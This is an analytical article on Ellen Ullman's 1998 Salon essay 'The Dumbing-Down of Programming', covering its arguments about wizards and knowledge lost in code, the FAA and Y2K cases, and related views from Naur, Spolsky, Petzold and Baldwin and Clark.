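# Ellen Ullman's "The Dumbing-Down of Programming" (1998)

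## May 1998: an engineer replaces Windows with Linux

"The Dumbing-Down of Programming" is a two-part essay by the American software engineer and writer Ellen Ullman, published in the online magazine Salon in May 1998. Ullman argues that when programming tools hide how a system works, the people who build with them lose the ability to understand the system, and so to repair or rethink it. In the first part, which is mostly a first-person story, she deletes Microsoft Windows from a spare computer, sets about installing its rival, Linux, and begins to look differently at the Microsoft tools she earns her living with.

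Salon ran the first part on May 12 in 21st, its technology section, and the second part the next day. David Combs (1998), in *lynx-dev lynx*, pasted part one into a mailing list for the text-only web browser Lynx on May 14. His copy preserves the original layout of two web pages, the first about the deleted system and the second about programming tools. The subtitle at the time described Ullman as rebelling against Microsoft, "My Computer" (the Windows desktop icon for opening the machine's disks) and "easy-to-use wizards". A wizard is a series of dialog boxes that generates a program or a setting from a few choices.

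### Ullman in 1998

Ullman wrote her first programs in 1978, according to Salon's *A woman's path to becoming a programmer* (2018), so she had about twenty years of experience by May 1998. In an October 1997 interview, Salon's *Elegance and Entropy*, she recalled that she came to programming after majoring in English, working as a videographer, pumping gas, answering telephones, and joining a Communist organization that expelled her. After the expulsion, she spent months working proofs in symbolic logic because nothing else calmed her down, and then got a programming job. Her employers kept trying to make her a manager, so she became a consultant to avoid managing programmers.

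Readers outside the industry knew Ullman for *Close to the Machine*, a memoir City Lights Books published in 1997. In *Women's Lives in Code* (2021), the historian Thomas Haigh chose it as one of two vivid depictions of programming work. An excerpt, *sliced off by the cutting edge* (Ullman, 1997), opens with the fear of obsolescence, the moment when a technical person loses sight of whatever is newest. Before her experiment with Linux, Ullman had also told Salon in the October interview that after ten or fifteen years of modifications no one person understands an old program. That worry does not depend on wizards, which weakens a sceptical reading of the 1998 essay as more of the same fear from a mid-career engineer who dislikes the new tools.

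In 1998, most office PCs used some version of Windows as their operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and on which other programs depend. Ullman had learned programming on UNIX, an older operating system that users control by typing commands. By the 1990s, Hewlett-Packard, Sun and IBM each sold their own UNIX. In the second part of the Salon essay, Ullman complains that they released it only as binary code, which machines can execute but people cannot practically read. Linux, which Linus Torvalds created in 1991, behaves much like UNIX but is open source, meaning that anyone may read and change its source code, the text of the program as people write it. Ullman compares the way enthusiasts passed Linux around to Soviet samizdat.

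### Taking Windows off the machine

Ullman went to the store to buy an upgrade to Windows NT Server, the business version of Windows, for an extra machine where she could install her clients' software. She instead bought a boxed copy of Slackware, a packaged version of Linux, which she considered useless for her consulting work. The only reason she gives is that she suddenly did not feel like treating Microsoft's system as inevitable.

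Ullman wanted to remove Windows before installing Linux. On UNIX, a user logged in as root, the account with unlimited permissions, can delete every file and directory on the machine by typing one short command in the top directory. Ullman remembers this as almost the first thing newcomers are taught, and she likes its assumption that the person at the keyboard knows what she is doing. Microsoft had built Windows on a different assumption, and she struggled to remove it. She had lost her original start-up disk and the system was too damaged to make another, so she tried a DOS installation diskette, boot disks from other machines and later versions of the utilities. Each attempt ended in an error message. One setup disk would work only on a machine that had no operating system.

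Two hours later she deleted Windows NT 3.51 anyway, along with a stray copy of Windows 95, and lost the sound, fonts, icons and menus. She thought of the scene in *2001* in which an astronaut shuts down the computer HAL one function at a time, but her machine seemed to her to be getting smarter, because from now on it would hold only what she had put there. She associates "intelligent" with a system that is clean, clear and knowable to its owner, and much of the essay depends on that definition.

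When she switched the bare machine on, it gave two long beeps and displayed NO ROM BASIC. For a moment she thought she had destroyed the read-only memory (ROM), the chips that hold a computer's permanent instructions. She searched the web until about one in the morning and found the answer in a list of frequently asked questions about disk drives.

IBM had put an interpreter for BASIC, a simple programming language, into the ROM of its first PCs so that a machine with no disk could still do something. According to an archived Microsoft support article, the start-up routine first checks the floppy drive for a usable disk. If it finds none, it reads the first sector of the hard disk and searches the partition table, the list of the disk's divisions, for one marked as bootable. If that fails too, it issues a call named interrupt 18H, which hands control to the BASIC in ROM. Only IBM's own PCs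 had BASIC there; on other makers' compatibles, the call typically produces the error message and the machine halts. Ullman's computer had gone through this whole sequence and halted because its disk no longer had a bootable partition, not because anything was broken.

The age of that last step thrilled her. She had not seen a PC with built-in BASIC in about sixteen years, yet this machine, which had no BASIC, still ran the instruction to start it.

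She kept reading and learned that her motherboard, the computer's main circuit board, came from a Taiwanese company that no longer existed. Nobody maintained its BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine, and one moment after midnight on December 31, 1999, that BIOS would reset the clock to 1980. Ullman explains 1980 as the year of the first IBM PC, but IBM announced the PC on August 12, 1981, as The Henry Ford's *Like Teaching an Elephant to Tap Dance* (2021) recounts. Microsoft's DOS, the system underneath early versions of Windows, counts years from 1980. Microsoft's *MS-DOS System Date Cannot Have a Year Past 2099* explains that DOS stores the year in seven bits as an offset from 1980, so it cannot represent an earlier year. The first PCs also had no battery to keep the clock running, and according to the website Wambooli (2013), they took the date to be January 1, 1980, unless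 the user entered another.

The fault was real. Microsoft's *Description of how the product handles dates* attributes some PCs' fallback to 1980 at the millennium to flaws in other vendors' hardware and BIOSes. So Ullman had found an old layer of the system, though the date is a counting convention, not a memory of the machine's birth as she describes it.

From these finds she describes the PC as a palimpsest, a parchment with older writing under the new. Windows is on top, with DOS under it, BASIC under DOS, and the date at the bottom. This is loose as engineering. Windows 95 did rest on DOS, but Windows NT did not, and DOS never ran on top of BASIC, which was only a fallback for when no system could start. The two discoveries support a more modest claim, that the designers of each generation of PC kept decisions from earlier ones long after the reasons had lapsed, in places where most owners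 would never look. Ullman concludes that people build computers the way they build cities, "over time, without a plan, on top of ruins."

### Six clicks

She now had two machines side by side. The Linux one, which she had managed to start from a floppy disk, showed a plain-text login prompt. The other ran Windows NT and had a screenful of programming tools from Microsoft, Symantec and Sybase, with which she was supposed to write serious code. She had always hated the labels on that screen, My Computer, My Documents and Network Neighborhood, which she calls "baby names". After an evening of removing layers of software from the Linux machine, she began to wonder what Windows NT was protecting her from.

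The people selling the tools told programmers that they didn't need to understand the underlying technology. The Salon essay reprints six excerpts from packaging, advertising and the trade press. According to a *PC Week* review of J++ 6.0, Microsoft's tool for the Java language, developers can create components for web pages "without having to manually code, or even learn, the markup language." (A component is a ready-made piece of software that a programmer uses without writing it and often without reading it.) An advertisement for Visual Internet Toolkit lists the major internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange files, mail and other data, and tells the buyer, "You really don't need to understand any of them". Many tools save typing, but these were marketed as a substitute for knowledge that clients hired programmers to have.

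Ullman's worked example is AppWizard, a part of Microsoft's Visual C++, which was a package for writing Windows programs in the language C++. In six clicks and three minutes it gave her the skeleton of an application, which compiled and ran at once. The skeleton contained:

| What AppWizard supplied | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Multidocument interface | Keeping several documents open inside one main window |
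| SQL Server support | Working with a database, often on another machine |
| OLE compound documents, as server and container | Placing this program's documents inside another program's, and the reverse |
| Messaging and Windows sockets | Sending mail and exchanging data over a network |
| Toolbars, status line, printing, print preview, 3-D controls | The standard look and commands of a Windows program |

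The process is as easy as Ullman says. A textbook, *Special Edition Using Visual C++ 6*, covers the same six dialog boxes, which set the type of document window, the database, compound documents, the program's appearance, comments and library settings, and the names of files and classes. Its instructions for a first program are to make one choice and then just click Next. Microsoft's *Using AppWizard to Create the Starter Application for Scribble* shows that the toolbar, printing and 3-D controls on Ullman's list are included by default.

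Ullman reports that AppWizard generated 36 C++ class definitions. A class is a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that work on it. Microsoft's *Viewing the Starter Classes* lists six for a plain starter program. Ullman had asked for nearly every feature on offer, which explains part of the difference, but she does not say how she counted.

To understand the generated code, she would need to read all 36 definitions and follow every call they made to the operating system and every reference to the Microsoft Foundation Classes, the library of standard Windows objects on which the code depends. She would also need to learn how a compound document works, how a program talks to a relational database or a remote data source, and how messaging works. She says none of this is trivial. Learning any one of these subjects could take a programmer far longer than the three minutes it took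 to add all the features.

The generated files contained comments marked TODO where Ullman was to fill in a few lines. After that she would drag ready-made text boxes and list boxes onto the windows and write a little code for each. Her own code had become a set of additions to Microsoft's structure. "I'm a scrivener here, a filler-in of forms, a setter of properties," she writes. She asks why she should study the rest when it already worked, her deadline was pressing, and the market had no interest in programs that did not fit the Microsoft system.

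Ullman goes a bit too far when she says that everything in the environment urged her not to look. In its tutorial, Microsoft tells programmers to "take time to examine the source code files", and AppWizard writes a ReadMe file explaining what each one does. The textbook also describes an option that creates an empty project, for anyone who would rather write the whole program by hand. Programmers could read AppWizard's output, but they had little incentive to, because the program ran without anyone reading it and no client would pay for the hours. Her case about incentives is therefore stronger than her case about concealment, at least for this tool. She admits that she felt the pull not to look, and likens it to the passivity of watching television.

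AppWizard leads Ullman to her thesis. The designers of Windows 95, working for people who knew little about computers, had wanted to hide complexity behind simple pictures and make users reluctant to look behind them. The same design had now reached programmers' own tools, in C++. As Ullman puts it, "Dumbing-down is trickling down." She accuses the vendors of being determined to infantilize programmers as they had infantilized everyone else. She doesn't show this, since a company can sell a time-saving tool without wanting its customers ignorant. Her thesis doesn't depend on the accusation, however. A home user who knows nothing about the lower layers can ask a programmer, but this works only as long as the programmer knows more than the user.

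In the last lines of part one, Ullman questions her own argument. If the person clicking through the wizard is an experienced engineer, who learned long ago what the tool contains and is ready to stop worrying about it, she may lose nothing by handing over the work. It may be "simply a form of storage", with the tool as a convenient place to keep what she knows. This is close to the textbook's case for AppWizard, that nearly all Windows programs need the same code for resizable windows and File menus, and that no one gains much by writing it again. It also distinguishes, as the AppWizard example did not, between a programmer who never learned how a window works and one who has written that code twenty times and is tired of it.

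Ullman's own night at the machine is evidence for both sides. She had known PCs with built-in BASIC, but sixteen years later she did not recognize the message. However, somebody had explained it in ordinary English in a FAQ, and she had recovered that knowledge by one in the morning. The knowledge in a wizard is stored as code, and she replies in part two that knowledge becomes something different when it is turned into code.

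## The argument that knowledge is lost when it passes into code

At the end of part one of her Salon essay, Ullman wonders whether a wizard is just a convenient place to store what an experienced engineer already knows. She answers in part two. She used to feel reassured when she walked past a large computer system, because she thought of its programs as a library of what people had learned about the world. She kept this belief through twenty years of work that gave her little reason for it.

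In Ullman's account, a group of programmers comes to understand a problem, writes a program to deal with it, and leaves. Their successors add code of their own and leave in turn. The program still contains the solution that the first group chose, but not the ones they rejected or their reasons. Eventually nobody knows the whole problem, so people can run the program but can't rethink it. Reading the source code helps only so much, because programmers wrote it to make a machine work, and a reader can absorb only a limited amount from thousands of lines. Ullman compares the passage of knowledge into code to water turning into ice. Nobody minds the loss until the program breaks or someone needs to change it in a fundamental way.

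Ullman can therefore reply to the storage objection that stored knowledge is useful only if someone can get it out again, and people get only results out of a program. A program that calculates a tax will go on calculating it long after everyone has forgotten why one group of taxpayers pays a different rate. But this reply doesn't show that the engineer in the objection loses anything, since she learned the material before she handed it over, and the loss falls instead on those who come after her and get the tool without her twenty years of experience.

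### Forgetting and never learning

Ullman does not distinguish between two ways of losing knowledge. An organization loses knowledge of its code when the staff who understand it leave, and this happens just as much with code written by hand. A programmer who relies on a wizard or a ready-made component never learned how it works in the first place. The company that sells the tool may still have that knowledge, and the harm is that the programmer depends on the company. Ullman writes that programmers adopt the vendor's assumptions along with its code, and that a clean dialog box hides bad engineering as well as complexity. The vendor also has less reason to design good programming interfaces and commit to them.

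As Ullman tells them, her two public examples, the year-2000 problem and the computers that controlled American air traffic, are about forgetting. She also lists many subjects that are "rushing into code", among them bookkeeping, drafting, spelling and differential equations. Many of these are skills that people outside programming used to practice themselves, but she offers no evidence about any of them. Her only evidence that never learning does harm is AppWizard and one story.

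The story is about a team redesigning its UNIX product for Windows NT. Most of the team knew Windows, Visual C++ and Microsoft's library of standard objects very well. They quickly produced thousands of lines of code and many screens of windows, toolbars and dialogs, with connections to networks and data sources. When the usual inexplicable faults appeared, these Windows programmers didn't know what to do. The UNIX-trained programmers fixed the faults by reading slowly through the code. Ullman says the system would not have existed without them, and attributes their success to their habit of treating a program as text they should expect to have to understand.

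One anecdote can show that this sort of thing happens and roughly when the problems appear. A manager who counted finished screens in the first weeks would have rated the Windows programmers far ahead. But the tools may not have been to blame, and the anecdote can't settle that. Because the product came from UNIX, the people who fixed it may already have known how it was supposed to behave, and Ullman doesn't say whether they did. They may also have been more experienced. She gives no count of faults or hours, and her sympathies throughout the essay are with UNIX.

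### Naur's theory of programming

If the UNIX programmers did succeed because they knew the product, their story would fit an argument that the computer scientist Peter Naur made in a 1984 lecture in Copenhagen, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur holds that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity in this sense if she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

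Naur argues that a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that no document can do for her. She can explain how each part of the program relates to what it deals with in the world, and why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can also see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur thinks nobody can write this last ability down as rules, because people recognize such similarities the way they recognize faces or tunes, without stated criteria.

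He supports this with two cases. In the first, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler (a program that translates source code into binary code). They had the annotated source code, full documentation and the original group's advice. Even so, several of their major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have ruined the design with patches. The original group saw the problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers took over the extended compiler without such advice, and after about ten years its original structure was still visible but no longer useful. In the second case, the programmers who installed and repaired a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories had worked on it since its design. They found faults using their memory and the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had manuals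 and training, but regularly got stuck on problems that the installers solved easily.

Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved, even if it still runs and produces useful results. He writes that reviving it from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

Naur's view is close to Ullman's argument about staff turnover, but less hopeful. Ullman thinks the knowledge is frozen in the code, where someone might conceivably recover it, while Naur thinks the most important part never entered the code. His cases don't directly support her complaint about tools, because they involve no wizards and the programmers had readable code and every reason to read it. But the complaint does follow from his view that the point of programming is to build a theory, since a tool that produces the program text without the theory leaves out the more important part.

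Other programmers have objected to the word "impossible". The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Miller quotes in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, believed that better documentation could convey everything needed to maintain and modify a program. Miller defends Naur by comparing programming to juggling, since someone could know every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle. That is true, but books do help people learn skills if they also practice. Sweigart (2025), in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, thinks documentation usually falls short because organizations neglect it once the software works, and that a programmer can work out a program from its source code, though inefficiently.

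Naur's practical advice is less absolute than his principle. He says that reviving a program is at best costly and may leave the new team with a different theory from the original one, so the team should usually discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. How much people can recover, and at what cost, remains in dispute. Ullman's air traffic control example gives some evidence on both questions.

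### The computers that nobody understood

Ullman had read in the *New York Times* in March 1998 that IBM had warned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, that its existing system would stop working reliably in 2000. IBM said the FAA should replace the system because there was "no one left who understands the inner workings of the host computer."

The Host computers were mainframes that IBM had installed between 1986 and 1988 at the 20 centers controlling aircraft in flight between airports. They processed radar data and flight plans, and warned controllers when aircraft were about to come too close together. *Air Traffic Control* (1998), a letter from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that IBM said it had lost the skills and tools to assess the microcode, the low-level instructions that serviced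 the processor itself. FAA officials were confident that they had dealt with the dates in the operating system and the air-traffic software, so IBM's warning covered less than Ullman's readers might have thought. Both of Ullman's mechanisms were at work in the microcode, because the FAA had left the inside of the processor to IBM, and IBM had lost the knowledge needed to assess it.

Spare parts were running out too. The FAA had six CLVM memory modules left, and IBM had dismantled the plants that made and refurbished such parts. FAA officials were no longer certain what CLVM stood for.

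The FAA then hired retired workers who knew the microcode and tested every component with diagnostic tools developed for the job, according to *FAA Systems* (1998), Willemssen's testimony to Congress that August as a GAO director. He found the work reasonable but unfinished. Computerworld's *One more air traffic system tested, 75 to go* describes a team of two retired IBM programmers and several FAA employees who checked about 5 million lines. Route Fifty's *FAA* (1998), citing the same FAA spokesman, puts the figure at over 1 million. The team worried most about the code that switched the mainframe from one cooling pump to another, since a machine that failed to switch would overheat. They found that the microcode stored the year as a number from 1 to 32, with 1975 as year 1, so 2000 was year 26 and the counter would not run out until 2007.

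IBM had taken no part in these tests and refused to endorse them. An industry analyst told Computerworld that she would not be flying that week. Route Fifty's *FAA inches toward modernization with new Host* (1999) reports that FAA and IBM technicians later tested the code and agreed that the old machines would not fail, but the FAA replaced them anyway to be safe.

By the end of September 1999, new processors were running at all 20 centers and at three sites that handle ocean traffic. The FAA had discarded the layer that IBM had forgotten and moved the old air-traffic software onto new machines. This first phase needed only 1,500 new lines of code for the 20 centers. Stefani (2000), in *Status Review of the Host and Oceanic Computer System Replacement Program*, put the program's total cost through 2008 at $607.3 million, including later work on software and on equipment such as printers.

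The FAA did not understand that software perfectly either. Stefani counted 28 unscheduled outages after the new computers came into use, and traced seven of them to errors in the existing software. The FAA never found the cause of four more, and restarting the computer fixed the problem. According to *Late Fix for FAA Y2K Glitch* (1999), two days before the end of 1999 the agency patched a date fault that it had missed when it certified its systems in June. If a Host computer had crashed and restarted just after midnight, it would have used backup data from 1999 instead of data from 2000, because 99 is greater than 00, and controllers would have seen aircraft up to ten seconds behind their true positions. Specialists found the fault on a Tuesday and had the fix in every Host computer by Thursday.

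Ullman had called the system "soon-to-fail", but Host kept running on its new machines until 2015. Its successor was built afresh, as Naur advised. The FAA awarded the contract in 2002 and planned to finish in 2010 for $2.1 billion, but software problems delayed the work for years, according to AINonline's *FAA Declares New En Route Automation System Operational* (2015). Since the new system also does more than Host did, its cost is not a fair measure of what a plain rewrite would have cost.

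The FAA could still find people who understood the microcode, but they were retired and relied on memory, as Naur would have expected. It also needed to know only one thing about dates. If it had asked twenty years later, it might have found nobody to hire.

### What the year 2000 showed

The same can be said, with less certainty, of the year-2000 problem as a whole, which Ullman presents as "an example on a vast scale of knowledge disappearing into code." Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, and many programs would take 00 to mean 1900. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) found hundreds of reported faults, most of them quickly corrected, and no serious disruption. Even the FAA's failures were brief. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, Willemssen (2000) describes how a system that warns of dangerous winds near airports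 failed at eight sites until staff restarted it. The longest interruption lasted 2 hours and 12 minutes.

The Senate committee estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion on the problem, and judged the spending necessary. Repairs to another FAA system give an idea of where such money went. In 1997, Hewlett-Packard warned of a date fault in the computers that managed the flow of air traffic across the country. Scanning programs could not find the faulty code, so FAA programmers worked nights and weekends, reading 1.3 million lines one at a time. They changed 150,000 lines and still weren't completely sure the changes would work, according to Route Fifty's *FAA corrects system bug, averts holiday travel crisis* (1997).

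Ullman later described Y2K as a real danger that programmers had averted. In a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, she said that they had gone back into machine code from the 1960s "without any backup", which was "really a chore". Some told her they were shocked that the code was still in use. She also said that the two-digit year had been a sensible choice when memory was scarce, and never a bug.

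That last remark weakens her use of the example in 1998. Programmers still knew why their predecessors had used two-digit years. They often didn't know where the dates were in each program or what would happen to them, but they could find out by reading and testing the code.

The smooth rollover doesn't prove that programmers understood everything they repaired, either. The committee was surprised by how little went wrong in countries that had prepared late, which suggests that some forecasts had been too gloomy. Most of the repairs abroad were temporary ones that set the clock back, which doesn't require understanding the program. Together, the FAA and year 2000 cases refute Ullman's claim that old programs leave people "little choice" between using them and throwing them away. Programmers recovered what they needed, at great expense and under a fixed deadline. But they needed only to keep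 old programs doing the same job, which is much easier than rethinking them, as Ullman said people could no longer do.

### Source code and its readers

Ullman grants that computing has become too complex for anyone to know every part of it in detail, that programmers have always had to specialize, and that some hiding of complexity is "useful and inevitable." But she asks programmers to notice what they are giving up, so that they don't become like mechanics who can swap parts but not fix them. This request is reasonable, but it leaves open the hard question of how a programmer should decide what she can safely not know.

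Ullman's main remedy is readable source code. Her Linux machine won't recognize its CD-ROM drive. She tries various commands, gives up, and then finds an FAQ that describes her exact problem, which is that the drive is wired wrong. As she takes the cover off the computer, she decides that engineers are turning to Linux because they want to get their hands on the system again and be able to examine the source code, which she calls the "real and unvarnished representation of the system."

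This is hard to reconcile with her point a few paragraphs earlier that a reader can absorb little from thousands of lines of code. Naur's compiler group had the source code and still misunderstood the design. Ullman reads no source code in her own story. Both times she gets stuck, another engineer's written explanation in plain English solves the problem. Open source matters here mainly because it lets many people study a system and tell others about it. It also lets people other than the vendor repair the system, which is useful when the vendor has forgotten how it works, but it doesn't give them the understanding they need to do so.

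Her other remedy is an interface that would let users start at an easy level and go "down" to a more exacting one as they learned, or back "up" to try something unfamiliar. This would help programmers who have never learned, because they could start at the easy level and still move beyond it, but it wouldn't help an organization whose experts have left. Ullman calls the interface a dream and doesn't say how to build it.

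The essay's most promising remedy for this loss is a scene that Ullman doesn't present as one. She joins more than 400 people at a meeting of the Silicon Valley Linux User's Group to hear Linus Torvalds. For an hour and a half, he talks about his current problem, a version of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for machines with several processors. When two processors might use the same memory, the kernel needs locks to keep one program from interfering with another. Too many locks slow the system down, but too few are dangerous, and fast processors make the conflicts harder to notice in testing. Torvalds explains which solutions he has weighed and the drawbacks of each, which Ullman says code leaves out. His talk is also close to what Naur recommends, that newcomers learn from the people who already have the theory.

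The next month's speaker is Marc Andreessen, the founder of Netscape, which released its web browser's source code the day before. At a party afterwards in a San Francisco club, Ullman writes, it is almost possible to believe for one night that getting the code to people who might understand it is enough. A projector shows what looks like the browser's source code on a screen, but hardly anyone is watching, and the text is too blurred and fast to read.

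## Readers, rival views and a revised text, 1998 to 2019

Few readers left a record of what they thought of the essay. With part one, Salon invited readers to discuss on its board, Table Talk, whether "easy" tools were changing the nature of programming and whether knowledge was disappearing into code. Combs copied part one, including the invitation, to the mailing list for Lynx, a text-only browser, under a subject line that called it off-topic but "VERY good". Part two followed two minutes later. People who work on a text-only browser were likely to sympathize with a writer who hated icons, so a recommendation there is weak evidence of what programmers in general thought.

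In August 1998, Harper's Magazine published Ullman's "Programming Under the Wizard's Spell", according to a University of Vermont page of extracts from *The Museum of Me* (2000), also by Ullman. The title and date suggest that the piece drew on the Salon essay, but they don't show how much text the two share. The following month, *The view from the code face* (McClellan, 1998), an article about programmers who had turned to prose, discussed Ullman's memoir at length but didn't mention the essay.

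Ullman returned to the subject in an undated interview, Christopher's *Ellen Ullman*. She says that open source is about the only technology that still interests her, because it lets technical people look past the graphics and wizards at the plumbing. "Plumbing is what keeps programming honest," she says. She also complains that a new generation of web developers regards all earlier software as bloated and finished, although a web page gave them far fewer controls than programmers on other systems had developed over thirty years. In this case, knowledge is lost because developers decide the older work isn't worth knowing, not because people leave the company or wizards hide the details.

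Ullman restated her argument most sharply in August 2000, in Arnow's interview with her for Britannica.com, *Technophilia and Its Discontents*. She says that programmers have to use more and more libraries (collections of ready-made code) that they aren't allowed to read, and that Microsoft's are badly documented, with no way for outsiders to tell how they work or how well. She compares this to a doctor who has to operate through a small opening and can't see the rest of the body. Surgeons in 2000 did operate through small openings, but they used a camera to see inside, so the comparison works only if the doctor has no such view.

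The interview also describes the problem of closed libraries, whose source code Ullman could not have read however diligent she was. She could have read the code that AppWizard generated, and lacked only the time and a reason to do so. Open source makes a library's code available, but it doesn't ease the deadlines that leave programmers too little time to read it.

### Stephenson, Spolsky and Petzold

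Three other writers took up the same question between 1999 and 2005. Their texts resemble Ullman's in places, but this is not evidence that they were answering her or had read her.

The novelist Neal Stephenson published *In the Beginning Was the Command Line* in 1999. He argues that a graphical interface is a set of metaphors, such as desktops and documents, that somebody else has chosen for the user. An unsaved document looks as permanent as ink on paper, but it disappears if the power goes out. Stephenson calls the resulting shock "metaphor shear". He still thinks it is reasonable for most people to let a company make some choices for them, because modern life contains too much detail for anyone to master.

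Stephenson names the two sides of the division this creates after the Morlocks and Eloi of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. In a passage that the English professor Alan Jacobs quotes in Christianity Today's *Computer Control*, a minority of Morlocks understand how everything works and are in charge, while the far more numerous Eloi get the gist without the effort. Jacobs recognized himself as an Eloi, although his colleagues took him for the English department's computer expert. In Stephenson's terms, Ullman's thesis is that the Morlocks are turning into Eloi. Stephenson is mostly concerned with computer users, who can get by without understanding as long as there are still Morlocks to call for help.

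Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, wrote about the Morlocks' own tools. In "The Law of Leaky Abstractions" (2002), he states that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree, meaning that the details they are supposed to hide sometimes come through. His main example is the pair of protocols that carry most internet traffic:

- IP sends data in small packets and promises nothing. Packets may arrive out of order, arrive twice or get lost.
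- TCP runs on top of IP. It numbers the data, waits for the other computer to acknowledge it, and sends again whatever goes missing. A program that uses TCP therefore sees a reliable stream and can ignore packets.

In Spolsky's example, if a pet snake has chewed through the network cable, no packets get through and TCP can't do anything about it. If the network is merely overloaded, some packets get through and TCP has to resend the rest, so everything works but very slowly. The idea of a reliable stream doesn't explain the slowness, so a programmer who wants to understand it has to learn about the packets that TCP was supposed to let her ignore.

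Spolsky applies this to tools that generate code, and concludes that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning. This may explain why Ullman's Windows programmers went very fast until the faults appeared and then got stuck. It also helps answer the question at the end of her part one, whether a wizard is only a place to store knowledge. A wizard saves time for an engineer who already knows what it contains, because she can deal with the leaks, while a beginner who uses one has only put off the learning until something breaks.

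Spolsky's law is less useful for deciding what to learn. The phrase "to some degree" covers both leaks that ruin a project and leaks that nobody notices, and he doesn't estimate how common either kind is. TCP, for example, is so dependable that many programmers never have to think about packets.

In October 2005 Charles Petzold, who wrote a standard textbook on Windows programming, gave a talk to a group of programmers in New York about how a tool affects their habits, called "Does Visual Studio Rot the Mind?" Visual Studio is the Microsoft package that Visual C++ became part of. Its IntelliSense feature lists possible names as the programmer types, so she no longer has to remember them. Petzold pointed out that it can list only what already exists. To get its help, a programmer has to write the small pieces before the code that uses them, even if she would rather start from the overall plan.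 He also objected to the code that Visual Studio generates for a program's windows, which programmers are warned not to edit.

Petzold used IntelliSense himself and admitted that Microsoft's libraries had grown too large to memorize. He offered no measurements, only his own programming experience. But his point about order is more specific than anything in Ullman's essay, because it identifies a particular way a tool changes how programmers think, even those who know the subject well.

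That same month, the blogger Holgate, in *If you enjoyed the Petzold thing earlier*, recommended Ullman's essay to readers who had liked Petzold's talk, and credited another blogger, Joey deVilla, with the link. He found Ullman very readable, especially for techies of "a certain age", and remarked that the week kept reminding him how long he had been in the business. Holgate half-jokingly presented the essay as an old programmer's complaint, and by then readers could take it that way.

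### The case for not knowing

Other writers saw forgetting about the machine as progress. The computer scientist David Gelernter wrote in *Machine Beauty* (1998) that complexity makes programs hard to build, and that every key step in the history of software moved away from the computer's physical structure. *Design Rules* (2000), by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School, makes this case most fully.

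Baldwin and Clark study modularity, the division of a product into parts that separate teams can design independently. The teams must follow shared rules for how the parts fit together, but can design the inside of their own part as they like. As Jacobs summarizes it in Christianity Today, modularity spreads out the design work, increases the number of possible designs, and lets a project go ahead even though nobody can foresee the result. Baldwin and Clark's main historical case is the IBM System/360, a family of mainframes announced in 1964. Its architects fixed the rules for connecting processors, disks, printers and programs, and left the internal design of each to others.

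On this view, a programmer who doesn't know what is inside a component has lost nothing she needed. The designers hid the contents so that they could change them later without affecting her work. Modules therefore let people build things that no individual could understand, and improve them faster.

Baldwin and Clark borrow the argument about improvement from the theory of financial options. Suppose a company tries new designs for two parts of a computer, and each new design is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than the old one. If the parts are so entangled that the company must accept both new designs or neither, it gains 2 when both are better, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise gains nothing. The average gain is one half. If it can accept either part alone, it gains an average of one half from each, or 1 in total. The modular computer improves twice as fast,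 and the people working on one part never have to understand the other.

The FAA's Host computers support Baldwin and Clark's argument. The boundary between the processor and the air-traffic software was stable enough for the FAA to replace the processor and keep the software, without anyone having to recover what IBM had forgotten about the microcode. Ullman gave Arnow an example of what open boundaries make possible. She said Microsoft's products were popular because someone at IBM had decided around 1980 that the PC would be an open platform that other companies could clone. She meant this as a criticism, since Microsoft had benefited from the clones' success and then protected its position with restrictive agreements. Anyone could replace the hardware, but customers found the operating system very hard to replace.

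Ullman concedes much of the case and has no reason to dispute that modules let people build more than anyone can understand. She complained to Arnow that the libraries were undocumented and unreliable as well as closed. Such a library also fails to meet Baldwin and Clark's conditions, because a programmer can safely ignore the inside of a module only if its external rules are complete and accurate.

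They would still disagree about faults that belong to no single module. Christianity Today quotes the computer scientist Daniel Hillis on what happens when a large system malfunctions. The programmers of each part can often show that their part does what it should, and often they are all correct. The mistake is in the specifications, which didn't account for how the parts would interact, and finding it requires somebody who knows more than her own module. Jacobs adds a political worry that people wrote the design rules for reasons of their own, and users who don't understand the rules can't question them.

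Modularity is therefore a good answer to Ullman when a part needs replacing, but a poor one when a fault comes from how parts interact. How much programmers should know about their neighbors' modules depends on how often each of these happens, and neither her anecdote nor the theory of options is enough to determine those frequencies.

### The chapter in *Life in Code*

In 2017 Ullman included the essay in *Life in Code: A Personal History of Technology*, which collects more than twenty years of her writing. Schweitzer Online's *Life in Code*, a bookseller's listing, gives the chapter's subtitle as "Some Thoughts on Programming, Knowing, and the Nature of 'Easy'". Reviewers saw foresight in her writing on other subjects. Publishers Weekly's *Life in Code* (2017) called her prescient about the digital divide, surveillance and the internet's tendency to separate people into silos. Bookforum's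 *The present as seen through the eyes of a Silicon Valley pioneer* opened with the ham radio her neighbor operated in the 1960s.

A note at the front of the book says that each chapter is dated by the year it was written. This chapter is dated 1998, but its text differs a great deal from the one in Salon. Ullman told Literary Hub, in *Ellen Ullman We Have to Demystify Code*, that the opening section of another essay in the book, from 1994, survives "almost verbatim", which isn't true of this chapter. Anyone who quotes the chapter as a document of 1998 may be quoting words that Salon never published.

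The book version omits the storage objection, which Ullman had answered in Salon with the passage about knowledge passing into code. That passage now comes later, after the discussion of the wizards and the UNIX programmers, as a separate, second worry. The chapter is easier to follow, but it has lost the best argument against its own position, which was also the only place where Ullman distinguished the veteran from the beginner.

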